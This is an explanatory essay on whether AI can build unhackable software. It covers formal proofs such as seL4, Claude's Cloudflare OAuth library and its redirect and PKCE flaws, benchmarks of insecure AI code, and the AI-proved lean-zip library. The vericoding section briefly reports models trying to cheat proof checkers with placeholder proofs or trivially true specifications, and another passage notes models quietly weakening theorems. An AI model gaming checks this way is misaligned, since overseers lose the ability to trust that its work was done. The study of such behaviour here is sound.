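# Asking AI for unhackable products, and using AI to attack other AI systems

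## What a claim of security says and how it is checked

Computer security is the work of keeping hardware and software doing what their owners intend while somebody tries to make them do something else. An attacker looks for a vulnerability (a usable flaw) and builds an exploit (a working method of using it). Makers of banking systems, aircraft and phones have always wanted products without such flaws. Now anyone can ask a large language model, an AI system trained on text that can also write computer code, for a program or a chip that nobody can break into. The same models can search for flaws, so one AI can attack a product that another AI built, or attack the other AI directly.

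As it stands, the request has no definite meaning. A phone may withstand every message that arrives over the network and still give up its contents to a thief who opens the case. "Unhackable" becomes a claim that somebody can check only after its maker has fixed three things:

- a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program or chip must and must not do;
- a threat model, which lists what the attacker can see and do;
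- a trusted base, which is everything the claim takes to be correct without proof, such as the processor and the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions).

The full claim then reads:

> If the trusted base behaves as modelled, then for every input the threat model allows, the specification holds.

Let B mean that the trusted base behaves as modelled, T be the set of inputs the attacker can supply, and S(x) mean that the specification holds when the product receives x. The security claim is B ⇒ ∀x ∈ T: S(x).

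An attacker may target any part of that sentence. The ordinary bug is an input in T for which S fails. An attacker can also make B false, for instance by reading one row of memory cells so often that bits flip in the next row (Rowhammer). The attacker can also do something that the threat model leaves out, such as timing the program's answers to guess a secret (one kind of side channel). Sometimes the attacker can cause harm without violating the specification, because the specification itself permits it.

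The seL4 microkernel is an example of a broad threat model that still excludes some attacks. A microkernel is the core of an operating system, cut down to the few functions that need full control of the hardware. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that seL4's C code meets its specification. They modelled the programs that run on it as free to change anything within their reach in any way, so the proof covers programs that are "benign, buggy, or malicious". It does not cover a person who irradiates or overclocks the processor until it makes mistakes, in which case Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, says "all bets are off".

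### A correct proof of a broken product

Take a bank's function for moving money between two accounts:

```
transfer(sender, receiver, amount):
    if amount <= sender.balance:
        sender.balance   = sender.balance - amount
        receiver.balance = receiver.balance + amount
```

The developers worry about overdrafts, so they specify that if the sender's balance is zero or more before the call, it is zero or more afterwards, whatever the amount. To prove this, let b be the sender's balance before the call and a the amount. If a ≤ b, the new balance is b − a, which is at least zero. If a > b, the function changes nothing and the balance stays at b. These are the only two cases, so the specification holds for every a.

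A customer with 50 in the account sends −100 to someone with 500. The condition −100 ≤ 50 is true, so the transfer goes ahead. The sender's new balance is 50 − (−100) = 150, and the receiver is left with 400. The customer has taken 100 from another person's account, and the proof is still correct. This is a logic bug, a flaw in which a program breaks its intended rules without crashing.

The example is realistic. PortSwigger's *Examples of business logic vulnerabilities*, a security vendor's training page, describes almost the same function and warns that developers and testers easily miss the flaw, especially since the bank's web page may block negative amounts before they reach the server. An attacker can steal money by sending a negative amount directly to the server, so the function is safe only under an unrealistic threat model in which everyone uses the web page. MITRE's *CWE-1284*,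 an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers the same mistake and lists an ATM simulator whose users could raise their balance with negative deposits or withdrawals.

Finding a better specification is harder than one might expect. "A transfer never creates or destroys money" is a sensible rule, but the faulty function satisfies it, because the balances total 550 both before the transfer (50 + 500) and after it (150 + 400). The function does violate "No account ever falls below zero", since the receiver might have had only 30. But a developer could satisfy that rule by adding a check on the receiver's balance, and the theft would still work against richer victims. The rule "A transfer never lowers anyone's balance except the sender's" catches the flaw. Proving it requires showing that r + a ≥ r, where r is the receiver's balance and a is the amount transferred. This is false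 when a is negative, so the proof fails unless the function rejects negative amounts.

Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, says that stating what we need is one of the hardest parts of software engineering. He argues that human programmers often use common sense to correct a slightly wrong requirement, but that requirements good enough for them may not be good enough when an AI generates the code. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic might say a proof like theirs shows only that the program has the same bugs as its specification. They answer that the seL4 specification is a third the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts, so people can reason about it more easily. This makes errors less likely but does not rule them out. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on proof as a defence against AI-assisted attacks, cites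 a 2024 paper that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon Web Services.

Sound proofs about two parts of a protocol can also leave the whole insecure, as happened with Wi-Fi's WPA2 protocol, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017). In WPA2, a device and an access point agree on a key through a "handshake" of four messages. An encryption scheme then scrambles each packet with a stream of bits computed from the key and a packet number. No number may repeat under the same key, since an eavesdropper who holds two packets scrambled with the same stream can cancel the stream out. In 2005 He, Sundararajan, Datta, Derek and Mitchell proved that the handshake yields a secret and strong key even against an attacker who tampers with messages and replays them. Other researchers had proved the encryption secure, provided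 that packet numbers never repeat.

The KRACK attack, discovered by Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, exploits the connection between the handshake and the encryption. The device installs the key when the third handshake message arrives, then sends an acknowledgement. The attacker blocks the acknowledgement, so the access point sends the third message again. The device then reinstalls the same key and resets the packet counter to zero. Packet numbers now repeat, and the attacker can decrypt traffic. Vanhoef writes in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that researchers had found no weakness in the handshake over its 14-year lifetime. The proof about the encryption assumed that packet numbers would not repeat under the same key, but the proof about the handshake did not require this.

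### Review, testing and proof

The oldest way of checking a program is review, in which somebody reads it. Its strength is that a reviewer who knows what banks are for may ask at once what happens with a negative amount, even though no document mentions it. Neither of the other methods does this automatically. But a reviewer gets tired and can follow only so many interacting parts. Cryptography Engineering attributes the KRACK oversight partly to this, and says protocols of that size are near the limit of what people can reason through.

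Testing means running the program and comparing what it does with what it should do. Fuzzing is testing on a very large scale, in which a tool generates millions of inputs and checks for crashes or other failures. Good fuzzers record which inputs reach new parts of the program and generate variations of those.

Tests cover only a sample of a program's possible inputs. A byte has 256 possible values, so a ten-byte input has 256^10, or about 1.2 × 10^24, possible values. A machine that ran a billion tests a second would need about 38 million years to try them all, and ten bytes is shorter than most e-mail addresses. Many programs also remember earlier inputs, so a tester would have to cover sequences as well as single values. Passing a set of tests is good evidence about the inputs tested but weaker evidence about similar ones, and an attacker is free to look for an input that nobody tried.

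Sampling is only part of the difficulty, because tests need a specification too, even if it is only a list of expected answers. A fuzzer that draws both positive and negative amounts for the transfer function will try a negative one almost immediately. But the program does not crash, and the sender's balance does not fall below zero, so a tool that checks only for those two events reports nothing.

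The same confidence in each module gives less confidence in the whole system as the number of modules grows. Meyer repeats Edsger Dijkstra's 1970 calculation that if each of N modules is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the whole system is correct with probability p^N. If p is 99.9%, a system of a thousand modules has about a 37% chance of being correct, and one of five thousand has less than a 1% chance.

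Formal verification covers every possible input instead of a sample. Someone proves mathematically that the program meets its specification, and a machine checks each step. The transfer proof above covered infinitely many amounts by splitting them into two cases, and large proofs use the same method many thousands of times. Meyer contrasts the certainty of a completed proof, "within the limits of the theory and the tools", with the partial hints that tests give.

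Some specifications make sense for very different programs, such as a web browser and a bank's software. One is memory safety, the property that a program never reads or writes memory it should not. A typical violation is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the space set aside for some data, and an attacker uses the excess to plant instructions. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* explains that the seL4 proof excludes buffer overflows and several other common errors. A general property like this saves people from writing a new specification for each program, but it also leaves a great deal out. The faulty transfer function, for example, is memory-safe.

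### What Rice's theorem rules out

No tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is secure. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide correctly and in finite time, for every program, whether the program has that property.

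No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it ever prints a secret key. If a procedure D could do this, then for any program P we could build a program Q that runs P with its output switched off and, if P finishes, prints the key. Q prints the key exactly when P finishes, so D's answer about Q would also settle whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can settle this for every program, so D cannot exist. A language model is a procedure running on a computer, so the limit applies to it too.

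The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs. People can still prove properties of particular programs, such as the transfer function or seL4. They can also build tools that sometimes stop without an answer, or that reject a few safe programs to be sure of catching every unsafe one. But developers have no guarantee that the search for a proof will end.

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes the division of labour that followed from Turing's result, in which a person or a machine finds a proof by any means and a small program, the proof checker, confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. This is why Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, thinks it does little harm if a language model invents nonsense while looking for a proof.

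### What seL4's proof cost and what it assumes

Before language models could write proofs, people wrote them by hand, and the seL4 microkernel is the usual example of how much work that took. Klein and colleagues report about 20 person-years of work and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. Kleppmann calculates that this is 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of the program. Not all of the C was verified. *Proof Statistics*, from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives the verified part as 7,500 lines. About 9 of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 into the seL4 proof itself. Designing and writing the microkernel had taken 2.2 person-years.

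The method explains why the proof took so much work. Klein and colleagues treated both the specification and the C program as machines that move from state to state, and showed that every move of the C program matches a move that the specification allows. They did this in two stages, using a more detailed specification as an intermediate step between the two. This required more than 150 invariants, which are statements that hold before and after every operation. For example, if object x refers to object y, then y refers back to x, directly or indirectly. Proving that every operation preserves every invariant took 80% of the effort in the first stage.

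Heiser says verification effort grows with roughly the square of the specification's size, and A Strange Attractor applies the same rule to lines of code. Linux has about 40 million lines, some 4,000 times as many as seL4. If repeating seL4 took 8 person-years, as its developers estimated, then by this rule Linux would take 8 × 4,000², or about 128 million person-years. The figure should not be taken literally, because it extrapolates very far from a single project. Splitting a system of size n into k independent modules would in theory reduce the effort from n² to n²/k, although Heiser calls this highly optimistic. Even so, the effort required helps explain why, as Kleppmann argues, most companies found it cheaper to accept their bugs.

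AI has begun to reduce the work of writing proofs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes an AI coding agent that wrote a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in about four days. A comparable proof had taken the essay's author several months by hand. The essay also warns that models sometimes quietly weaken the statement they are supposed to prove, so a person still has to read what the theorem claims.

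For all that work, the seL4 proof remains a conditional statement, and the project publishes the conditions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these:

| Part of the system | What the proof takes for granted |
|---|---|
| Assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM processors | The instructions that enter and leave the microkernel and access hardware directly are correct |
| Boot code, about 1,200 lines | The microkernel has loaded correctly and reached a consistent starting state |
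| Hardware | The processor works as the formal model predicts, within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Caches and stored address translations | The assembly code manages them correctly, and they do not affect the microkernel's behaviour |
| Virtual memory | The developers wrote down all the conditions under which the microkernel's own memory behaves normally; the proof tool does not force this list to be complete |
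| Devices with direct memory access | They are absent, or they never overwrite the microkernel |
| Information channels (for the confidentiality proof only) | The model contains every channel through which secrets can leak |

The developers say they know the last assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing. They also assume that the logic behind the proof is consistent and that their proof checker checked this proof correctly, and they consider both far more likely to hold than anything in the table. In 2009 they also had to assume that the compiler was correct. That assumption is no longer needed for some processors, where an automatic tool proves that the machine code matches the C. Heiser adds that the verification so far applies only when seL4 runs on a single processor core, a restriction that matters on modern hardware.

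Student projects and a port to another processor had found 16 defects in seL4's C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification then found another 144. This isn't a fair comparison of testing and proof, because those projects were hardly a determined testing campaign. A stricter comparison comes from *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, a study that seL4's developers quote. Its testing tool found cases of wrong machine code in every compiler the researchers tried except the formally verified CompCert, which they tested for about six years of processor time.

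The seL4 developers still run hundreds of tests on every change to their microkernel, partly to confirm that the specification describes what they meant. By their account, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. In the same period, they have found small defects in every category the proof left unverified, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers.

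## Code written on request: Cloudflare's OAuth library and tests of secure coding

Few programs have a proof like seL4's. Usually, somebody reviews the code and it has to pass a set of tests. In early 2025 Cloudflare, which runs websites and applications for other firms, worked this way in public on a library that handles login permissions. Claude, a language model from Anthropic, wrote most of the code, and Cloudflare left the prompts in the published history of changes. In the library's notes, which gregorywegory quoted on the forum Hacker News, Cloudflare says that its engineers "thoroughly reviewed" Claude's output with attention to security and the relevant standards.

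Cloudflare's OAuth library was written under unusually good conditions. An expert asked for the code, its requirements were set out in a public document, and experts read the result. In remarks reproduced by Willison (2025), Kenton Varda, the engineer who led the work, called it "a pretty ideal use case" because the standard and the platform were both well known and the specification was clear. He estimated that the library took him a few days with AI and would have taken weeks or even months by hand. Replying to srhtftw, another Hacker News user, he counted about five days on which he did a lot of work on it.

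### How OAuth passes on permission

OAuth is a standard that lets a person give one program limited access to their account on another service without handing over the password. Cloudflare wrote the library for the service's side of the exchange. Suppose Ana wants an AI assistant to read her files on a storage service:

1. The assistant's developers register it with the storage service in advance. They receive an identifier for the assistant and list the web addresses to which the service may send users back.
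2. Ana clicks "connect". The assistant sends her browser to the storage service, along with its identifier and one of those return addresses (the redirect URI).
3. Ana logs in at the storage service and approves the request.
4. The service sends her browser to the return address with a short-lived code attached.
5. The assistant passes the code to the service and gets a token in exchange.
6. The assistant shows the token with every later request. Anyone who holds the token can do whatever Ana permitted.

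*OAuth 2.0 Redirect URI Validation Falls Short, Literally*, by Innocenti, Golinelli and colleagues, explains that the return address determines where users go, along with their security tokens. The service therefore has to check in step 2 that the address is on the list from step 1.

An extension called PKCE guards against theft of the code in step 4. At the start, the assistant generates a random secret and sends the service only a hash of it, a short value that is easy to compute from the secret but practically impossible to reverse. In step 5 the assistant sends the secret itself, and the service checks that it matches the hash, so a thief who has only the code cannot complete the exchange.

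### Two missing checks

Cloudflare's library did not check the return address in step 2. Cloudflare's advisory, listed in a public database as OSV's *@cloudflare/workers-oauth-provider missing validation of redirect_uri on authorize endpoint* (2025), describes how an attacker could exploit this. If Ana has already connected the assistant to her storage, an attacker can lure her to a malicious website that sends her browser to the storage service with the assistant's real identifier and the attacker's own return address. The service recognises the assistant, approves it again without asking her, and sends the code to the attacker, who may then be able to take over her access and impersonate her. PKCE does not prevent this, because the attacker started the exchange and can choose the secret.

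The attack works only if the service approves returning programs automatically. Developers who build on the library decide whether to allow this, and Cloudflare concedes that many applications do. The library did check the return address in step 5, but by then the code had already gone to the wrong place. The flaw's official US record, NVD's *CVE-2025-4143 Detail*, dates from 30 April 2025 and gives Cloudflare's severity score of 6.0 out of 10.

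The second flaw, described in OSV's *@cloudflare/workers-oauth-provider PKCE bypass via downgrade attack* (2025), let an attacker make the service skip the PKCE check. In a typical downgrade attack, the attacker strips the hash out of the request in step 2, so the service has nothing to compare in step 5 and lets the exchange through. The flaw made a stolen code usable, but the attacker still had to steal the code some other way. *CVE-2025-4144* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes PKCE as an additional layer of defence that is optional in OAuth 2.0 and compulsory in the draft of OAuth 2.1. Cloudflare fixed both flaws in version 0.0.5.

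Cloudflare responded to the first flaw in the advisory itself, where the library's author wrote that he was well aware of the rule and thought about it a lot during the design, but then forgot to make sure the check was in the code. As he put it, "he knew what he was doing but flubbed it". He blamed himself, not Claude. But Claude had not supplied the check either, even though, by his own account, omitting it is a well-known, basic mistake that the standard covers at length.

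### Why the review missed them

The review did catch other serious mistakes. Claude had written code that encrypted users' stored data and locked the encryption key with a hash of the user's token. The library also used that hash as the token's public ID and stored it beside the locked key, so anyone who could read the database could have decrypted the data. Varda noticed this and told Claude to derive the two values in different ways. He also noticed that Claude was keeping a "backup" of the encryption key in the same record, which defeated the purpose of the encryption.

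In both cases Varda was looking at a line of code that was wrong, whereas the return-address check was missing. According to the library's notes, security experts had compared every line with the standards, which is a good way to find bad lines. To find missing ones, a reviewer has to take each rule in the standard and look for the code that enforces it.

The library's tests hadn't covered the missing check either. Miggo's *CVE-2025-4143*, an entry in a security vendor's database, explains that Cloudflare's repair added the check and a test that the service rejects an invalid return address. Neil Madden, a former security architect at the login-software company ForgeRock, read the repaired library in June 2025 and still found the tests "woefully inadequate" for such a critical service. He wanted at least one test for every "must" and "must not" in the standard, but saw only tests of basic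 functions. Hacker News users argued over his review after itsadok (2025) posted it there as *A look at Cloudflare's AI-coded OAuth library*.

Madden's most telling discovery was a small bias in how the library generated token IDs. It picked each character from a set of 62 letters and digits by drawing a random byte and taking the remainder after division by 62. Because 256 = 4 × 62 + 8, eight of the characters each come up five times in 256 and the other 54 only four times. Madden did not think anyone could exploit this, and a 32-character ID would lose only roughly 0.14 of its 190 bits of randomness. But this is a classic beginner's mistake, and Claude made it in the first version. Madden took its survival as a sign that no expert had really read every line. He also pointed out that one developer had put 21 changes straight into the main version on the first day with no trace of a review,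 although someone may have reviewed them later.

Madden disliked a setting that let web pages from any site call the library and read its responses, but the change history shows that the human engineers, rather than Claude, had decided on it.

Ory's *Cloudflare, please don't vibe code your own crypto* partly blames speed, because reviewers have to understand the code in detail and the next prompt may change it substantially. Ory sells competing login software, so it has a reason to be harsh, but Varda's estimate of days instead of weeks means reviewers had much less time to get used to the code.

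### Code that works for everyone except the attacker

H is the set of inputs that honest users send, and T, as before, is everything an attacker can send. Cloudflare's library behaves identically on every input in H with or without the return-address check, because an honest program always gives a return address from its own list. A developer who tries out the login sees it work in both versions, and every test that imitates an honest user passes in both. The versions differ only on inputs that are in T but not in H, and the usual request ("build a login library that does the following") doesn't mention these.

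The missing check is therefore a different kind of failure from the bank transfer with a negative amount, where the written specification lacked the rule. The rule for this check had been in a public standard for years and the author knew it, but nothing in the ordinary work of writing and testing the code reminded the author of it.

Willison had run into nearly the same problem in November 2024. He had Claude build a small OAuth prototype on his phone, and it worked apart from some missing error handling. Somebody else pointed out that the code never checked a value called "state", which a program uses to confirm that it started the login it is completing. Without that check, an attacker can get a victim's browser to complete the attacker's login, so that the victim uses the attacker's account without noticing.

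### What happens across thousands of programs

One library with two flaws is not enough to estimate how often AI-written code is insecure. A good measurement has to check whether the code works as well as whether it is secure, because a server that answers every request with an error message is hard to attack but useless. *BaxBench* (2025) checks both, using 392 tasks made by combining 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. Each task asks a model to write the complete server side of a web application, and the benchmark runs functional tests on the result and then attacks it with working exploits. Of the eleven models in the original evaluation, even the flagships rarely produced code that was both correct and secure. Those models date from early 2025, so their scores are out of date.

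Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, looked only at security, but at many more programs. They wrote 500 requests that a developer might plausibly make, such as a C function that reads n integers and returns them in an array, and gave each one to seven models. Their tool, COBALT, reported at least one flaw in 55.8% of the 3,500 programs. The rates ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. They depended even more on the task:

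| Subject of the request | Programs with a reported flaw |
|---|---|
| Integer arithmetic | 87% |
| Memory allocation | 67% |
| Input handling (database queries, file paths, shell commands) | 56% |
| Passwords and login sessions | 44% |
| Cryptography | 25% |

COBALT first searches the code for suspicious patterns. Where it can, it then turns the suspected flaw into a formula and passes it to Z3, a solver that looks for values that make the formula true. For example, a program might reserve memory for n integers of four bytes each by computing 4 × n. In 32-bit arithmetic, results start again from zero at 2³². Z3 finds n = 2³⁰ + 1, for which 4 × n is 2³² + 4, which wraps around to 4. The program therefore reserves four bytes, enough for one integer, and then writes more than a billion integers past the end of that memory. Z3 confirmed 1,055 flaws this way, and the rest of the 55.8% is based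 only on pattern matches.

Blain and Noiseux call these 1,055 flaws proven exploitable, which is too strong. Z3 has proved that a bad value of n exists if n can be any 32-bit number and the multiplication happens in 32 bits. On a 64-bit computer, the program would normally multiply in 64 bits, where 2³² + 4 fits easily. Even on a 32-bit machine, an attacker needs some way to choose n, which depends on the rest of the product. The solver's result therefore assumes a particular processor and threat model.

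Still, many of the flaws are real. Blain and Noiseux selected seven findings and wrote small programs to exploit them, and six of the attacks succeeded. One extracted every record from a test database, including a made-up credit card number. Another recovered a six-letter password from its stored hash in a hundredth of a millisecond by looking up the hash in a table prepared in advance. The seventh failed only because the current version of Python blocks that attack automatically.

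Blain and Noiseux, who also founded the company behind COBALT, conclude that formal checking with Z3 is the only way to establish such flaws. They ran six widely used checking tools on an earlier set of 250 programs, and together the tools caught only 2 of the 90 flaws that Z3 had confirmed. The tools may be unable to detect arithmetic overflows, as Blain and Noiseux argue, or their makers may have chosen not to flag every unguarded multiplication. The study doesn't report COBALT's false alarm rate on hand-checked code, so the 55.8% is best read as the share of programs worth a second look.

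### Asking for secure code, and asking for a review

Blain and Noiseux tested whether adding security instructions to the requests would help, using the earlier set of 50 requests and five models. They told the models to follow security best practice, guard against integer overflow and write code fit for production. In a separate experiment, they took 89 programs with solver-confirmed flaws and asked the model that had written each one to review it for vulnerabilities.

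| Model | Flawed, ordinary request | Flawed, with security instructions | Own flawed programs recognised in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 70% | 14 of 17 |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 58% | 12 of 18 |
| Mistral Large | 66% | 54% | 17 of 17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 62% | 13 of 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 60% | 14 of 18 |
| All five | 64.8% | 60.8% | 70 of 89 |

With the instructions, the number of flawed programs fell from 162 to 152 out of 250. Chance alone could explain a difference of ten in samples of this size, and Blain and Noiseux call it noise. A larger experiment might find a modest benefit, since two of the models improved by 8 and 12 points and results were somewhat better for requests about passwords and cryptography. But the memory-allocation programs hardly changed, even though the instructions specified the exact mistake to avoid. Blain and Noiseux suspect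 the cause is the training data, because most C code on the internet also lacks the guard, which may have taught the models that the unsafe line is the normal way to reserve memory.

The models did much better at review, recognising 79% of their own flawed programs as flawed. They evidently had some relevant knowledge that they had failed to use while writing the code. This fits the explanation above, because a request for a review makes considering an attacker's inputs part of the task.

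The study has no control group for this figure, though, because Blain and Noiseux did not give the models any secure programs to review. A model that answered "vulnerable" every time would score 100%. Mistral Large's perfect score may therefore reflect skill at finding vulnerabilities or a tendency to report them in every file, which would soon lead developers to stop reading its warnings.

If the 79% figure is accurate, a round of self-review is clearly worthwhile. Z3 had confirmed flaws in 36% of the programs in this set. If developers correctly repaired everything the models recognised, that share would fall to about 8%, a far larger improvement than the security instructions produced. A large product would still be far from unhackable, because an attacker needs only one remaining flaw. If a review has a 79% chance of catching each of 20 such flaws, the same multiplication as in Dijkstra's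 calculation gives it less than a 1% chance of catching them all.

### Newer models and human programmers

*Broken by Default* tested an older and a newer model from each of two makers. GPT-4o, from 2024, produced 312 flawed programs out of 500, and GPT-4.1, from 2025, produced 270, a difference that is probably not due to chance. Llama 3.3 produced 292 and the later Llama 4 Scout produced 303, which is too small a difference to show which is better. Scout also uses far fewer parameters at a time than Llama 3.3, so it is not simply an improved version of that model.

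Blain and Noiseux ran their tests in the first half of 2026 but left out the more capable models of the time, such as Claude Opus, partly because of the cost. They expect their results to hold for those models too. This is a guess, and it deserves little weight because those models have become much better at programming in general.

They did not check whether the programs worked, so their figures also cannot separate safer code from code that merely works more often. A benchmark like *BaxBench* can make that distinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model builds 50 working applications out of 100 and that exploits succeed against 25 of them. A new model builds 90 that work, and exploits succeed against 45. A working application is still just as likely to be exploitable, and there are now 45 exploitable ones in use instead of 25, even though the number that are both correct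 and secure has also risen from 25 to 45. To show that newer models are safer, a study has to show that a smaller share of their working programs can be exploited.

A defender of AI-written code can reply that human code is flawed too, and Madden's experience supports this. ForgeRock had hundreds of security bugs in its OAuth software, despite running hundreds of thousands of automated tests on every change and having experts review the code carefully. He thought Cloudflare's library was probably no worse than what a person would have written, though he knew many engineers who would have done better. Nobody wrote a second version of the library by hand, so this case can't show whether human code would have been more secure.

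Neither *BaxBench* nor *Broken by Default* settles it either, since neither gave its tasks to human programmers. If most human C code lacks the overflow guard, as Blain and Noiseux say, COBALT would presumably flag much of it too. Another often-cited figure also lacks a human comparison. In a 2022 study, Pearce and colleagues found vulnerabilities in 40% of the suggestions made by GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant.

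Two studies from 2023 compared programmers who had an AI assistant with programmers who didn't. In Sandoval and colleagues' study, which used C, those with an assistant wrote at most 10% more critical security bugs. Sandoval's group considered this effect small, though Blain and Noiseux cite it against the assistants. Perry and colleagues found a larger effect. Their participants wrote significantly more vulnerabilities when they used an assistant, and were more confident that their code was secure. Both experiments used assistants that are now several generations old, so they are weak evidence of how often today's models make mistakes. The overconfidence may well have outlasted those assistants, because it came from the programmers, who had watched the code work.

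## A compression library written and proved by AI agents, then attacked by one

Cloudflare's OAuth library had been reviewed and tested. In early 2026, AI agents wrote lean-zip, a library that compresses and unpacks data. It also came with a machine-checked proof. Less than eight weeks after work on it began, a researcher had another agent try to break it.

Unpacking programs make good targets because they follow instructions in files from strangers. The zlib, gzip and ZIP formats use a method called DEFLATE, which shortens data in two ways. It replaces repetitions with references to earlier text, so "banana" becomes the letters b, a, n and then the instruction "go back two letters and copy three". It also gives common symbols shorter codes than rare ones. An attacker can write a file that contains the instruction "go back 500 letters" when the program has unpacked only three. A program that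 doesn't check the distance then reads the memory before its output, which violates memory safety.

### How the agents built it

Kim Morrison, an engineer at the non-profit that develops Lean, ran the project. Lean is a programming language and a proof checker in one, so a developer can write a program and prove theorems about it in the same system. Morrison used Claude, with no special training or tools for writing proofs. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, lists four steps:

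1. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of the widely used C library zlib, including DEFLATE.
2. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests.
3. Claude proved properties of the new code as theorems.
4. Work started on a faster version, with a proof that it gives the same results as the first. This was unfinished when de Moura wrote.

*My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (CC, 2026) counts about 660 sessions with Claude's coding agent and about 653 accepted batches of changes between 19 February and 22 April, or roughly ten of each a day. De Moura announced the main theorem on 28 February, so if CC's starting date is right, the first proof took at most nine days. Some accounts credit ten agents with the work, but that number probably comes from another project. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reports that ten agents built a small programming language in a weekend.

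De Moura, who has an interest in Lean's success, says Claude needed "minimal human guidance". Morrison presumably still decided which properties were worth proving, since de Moura describes a process in which a designer states a property and an AI formalizes it. Slides from Lean (2026) give more detail about the human role in another project, in which Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to verify the part of the Move programming language that controls how programs share data. Claude repaired broken proofs and filled in routine cases, but new proof strategies still had to come from a person. The work took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI.

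### Vericoding in 2025

In 2025, researchers were still measuring this skill on short exercises. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) define "vericoding" as having a language model write code together with a proof that the code meets a given specification. They collected 12,504 specifications in three languages and tested nine models on a large part of them. Each model received a specification with gaps for the code and the proof. If the proof checker rejected its answer, the model received the error messages and tried again, usually with a limit of five attempts in total.

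| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers that fill in much of the proof, while in Lean the model has to write more of it. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that models learned Lean mainly from mathematics and saw few proofs about programs.

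Models sometimes tried to cheat by inserting Lean's "sorry", a placeholder that makes the checker accept a missing proof, or by replacing the specification with one that is always true. The researchers' script blocked both tricks. Faulty specifications were a more persistent problem. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful answers by hand, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. In those cases, the model had proved something other than what the exercise intended.

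Most of these exercises needed fewer than 100 lines of code, so a whole compression library was a much bigger task. Better models only partly explain the progress. Bursuc and colleagues point out that a person writing Lean constantly sees what remains to be proved, while their models got that information only five times per exercise. Claude had hundreds of sessions for lean-zip. The scores in the table are now a year old, but the exercises are still used. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a thesis from May 2026, takes them as its main broad benchmark and adds a second in which models complete proofs inside an existing code base, which is closer to the work on lean-zip.

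### What the main theorem states

Let C(d, ℓ) be the file that lean-zip produces from data d at compression level ℓ, a setting that trades speed against size. Let D(x) be the result of unpacking file x, which is either ok(d), meaning success with data d, or an error. Write |d| for the length of d in bytes. The theorem de Moura announced is:

> For all d and ℓ: if |d| < 2³⁰, then D(C(d, ℓ)) = ok(d).

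In words, any data under about 1 GB that is compressed with lean-zip, at any compression level, will unpack to the original data, a guarantee that no set of tests could establish.

The 1 GB limit comes from the proof and has nothing to do with compression. The program uses "fuel", a counter that goes down with every step and so guarantees that the program eventually stops. Claude had to prove that the counter never runs out too early, and it limited the data size to make this proof work. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit.

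It was gone by June 2026. In the version on Lean's slides, the caller chooses a maximum output size m, and the theorem is that if |d| ≤ m, then D(C(d, ℓ), m) = ok(d). Such a cap is useful against a zip bomb, a small file that unpacks into enough data to fill the computer's memory. The theorem proves that the cap never blocks lean-zip's own files when their contents fit within m, but not that D stops at m when given a zip bomb.

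### What the theorem leaves out

A compressor that returns its input unchanged satisfies the theorem. If C(d, ℓ) = d and D(x) = ok(x), then D(C(d, ℓ)) = ok(d) for all data d, even though C doesn't make the data any smaller.

No compressor can shorten every input without losing information, so adding that requirement to fix the specification would make it impossible to meet. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings, so at least two inputs would have to share an output, and D could not tell which one to return. A workable rule would have to be weaker, such as requiring that the output never be more than a few bytes longer than the input, but the do-nothing compressor would still satisfy that rule.

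The theorem also doesn't involve the published DEFLATE format. If Claude had misread the standard in the same way while writing C and D, the theorem would still hold, but other programs could not open lean-zip's files. Testing lean-zip on one file compressed by zlib, the original C library, would reveal either a private format or a compressor that does nothing. De Moura says that passing zlib's tests confirmed that the two libraries behave the same, but the tests can confirm this only for the cases they contain.

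The theorem's largest security gap is that it constrains D only on files that C has written, while an attacker can send any file. Even honest users' files often come from elsewhere, since DEFLATE allows many ways of encoding the same data and, as Senjak (2018) notes, there are other compressors, such as Google's Zopfli. The theorem covers every possible piece of data, but only when the user behaves honestly and uses lean-zip at both ends, so it is closer to Cloudflare's tests than it first appears. The similar round-trip theorems that De Moura reports for raw DEFLATE and gzip have the same gap, and he mentions no theorem about malformed files.

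Lean closes part of this gap. When a program reads an item from a list, Lean requires either a proof that the item exists or a check while the program runs. An instruction to go back 500 letters when there are only three should cause an error instead of a stray memory read. This protection applies to every file and does not depend on the round-trip theorem.

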